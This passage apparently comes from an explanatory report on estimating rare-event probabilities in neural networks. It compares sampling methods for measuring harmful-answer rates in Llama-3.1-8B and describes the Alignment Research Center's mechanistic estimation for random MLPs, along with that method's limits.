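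The results for the larger Llama-3.1-8B don't show a clear advantage over plain sampling. For requests about disinformation, harassment and illegal goods, the method's estimates were closer to the true rates of harmful answers than those of two other methods that learn where to sample. But the true rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, so these weren't very rare events. Harmful answers made up 2.9%, 2.3% and 0.6% of the method's samples, so illegal goods was the only category where it found them much more often than plain sampling would.

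The largest measured gain comes from calculating how each layer transforms the distribution of inputs, without running the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this by tracking the average of each activation, how activations vary together, and some of the ways their distribution departs from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

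The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, whereas sampling would nearly always have returned zero. However, the most detailed version did worse than sampling in networks with eight hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

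A more serious limitation is that these networks were untrained, with random weights. Their activations stay close to a bell curve, so a few corrections describe them well. Training can make some departures from the bell curve important, and the method cannot identify which ones to track. The center hopes to extend it by recording during training which departures matter. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve the estimates, which also starts with random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the center, calls doing the same for trained networks "remarkably hard".
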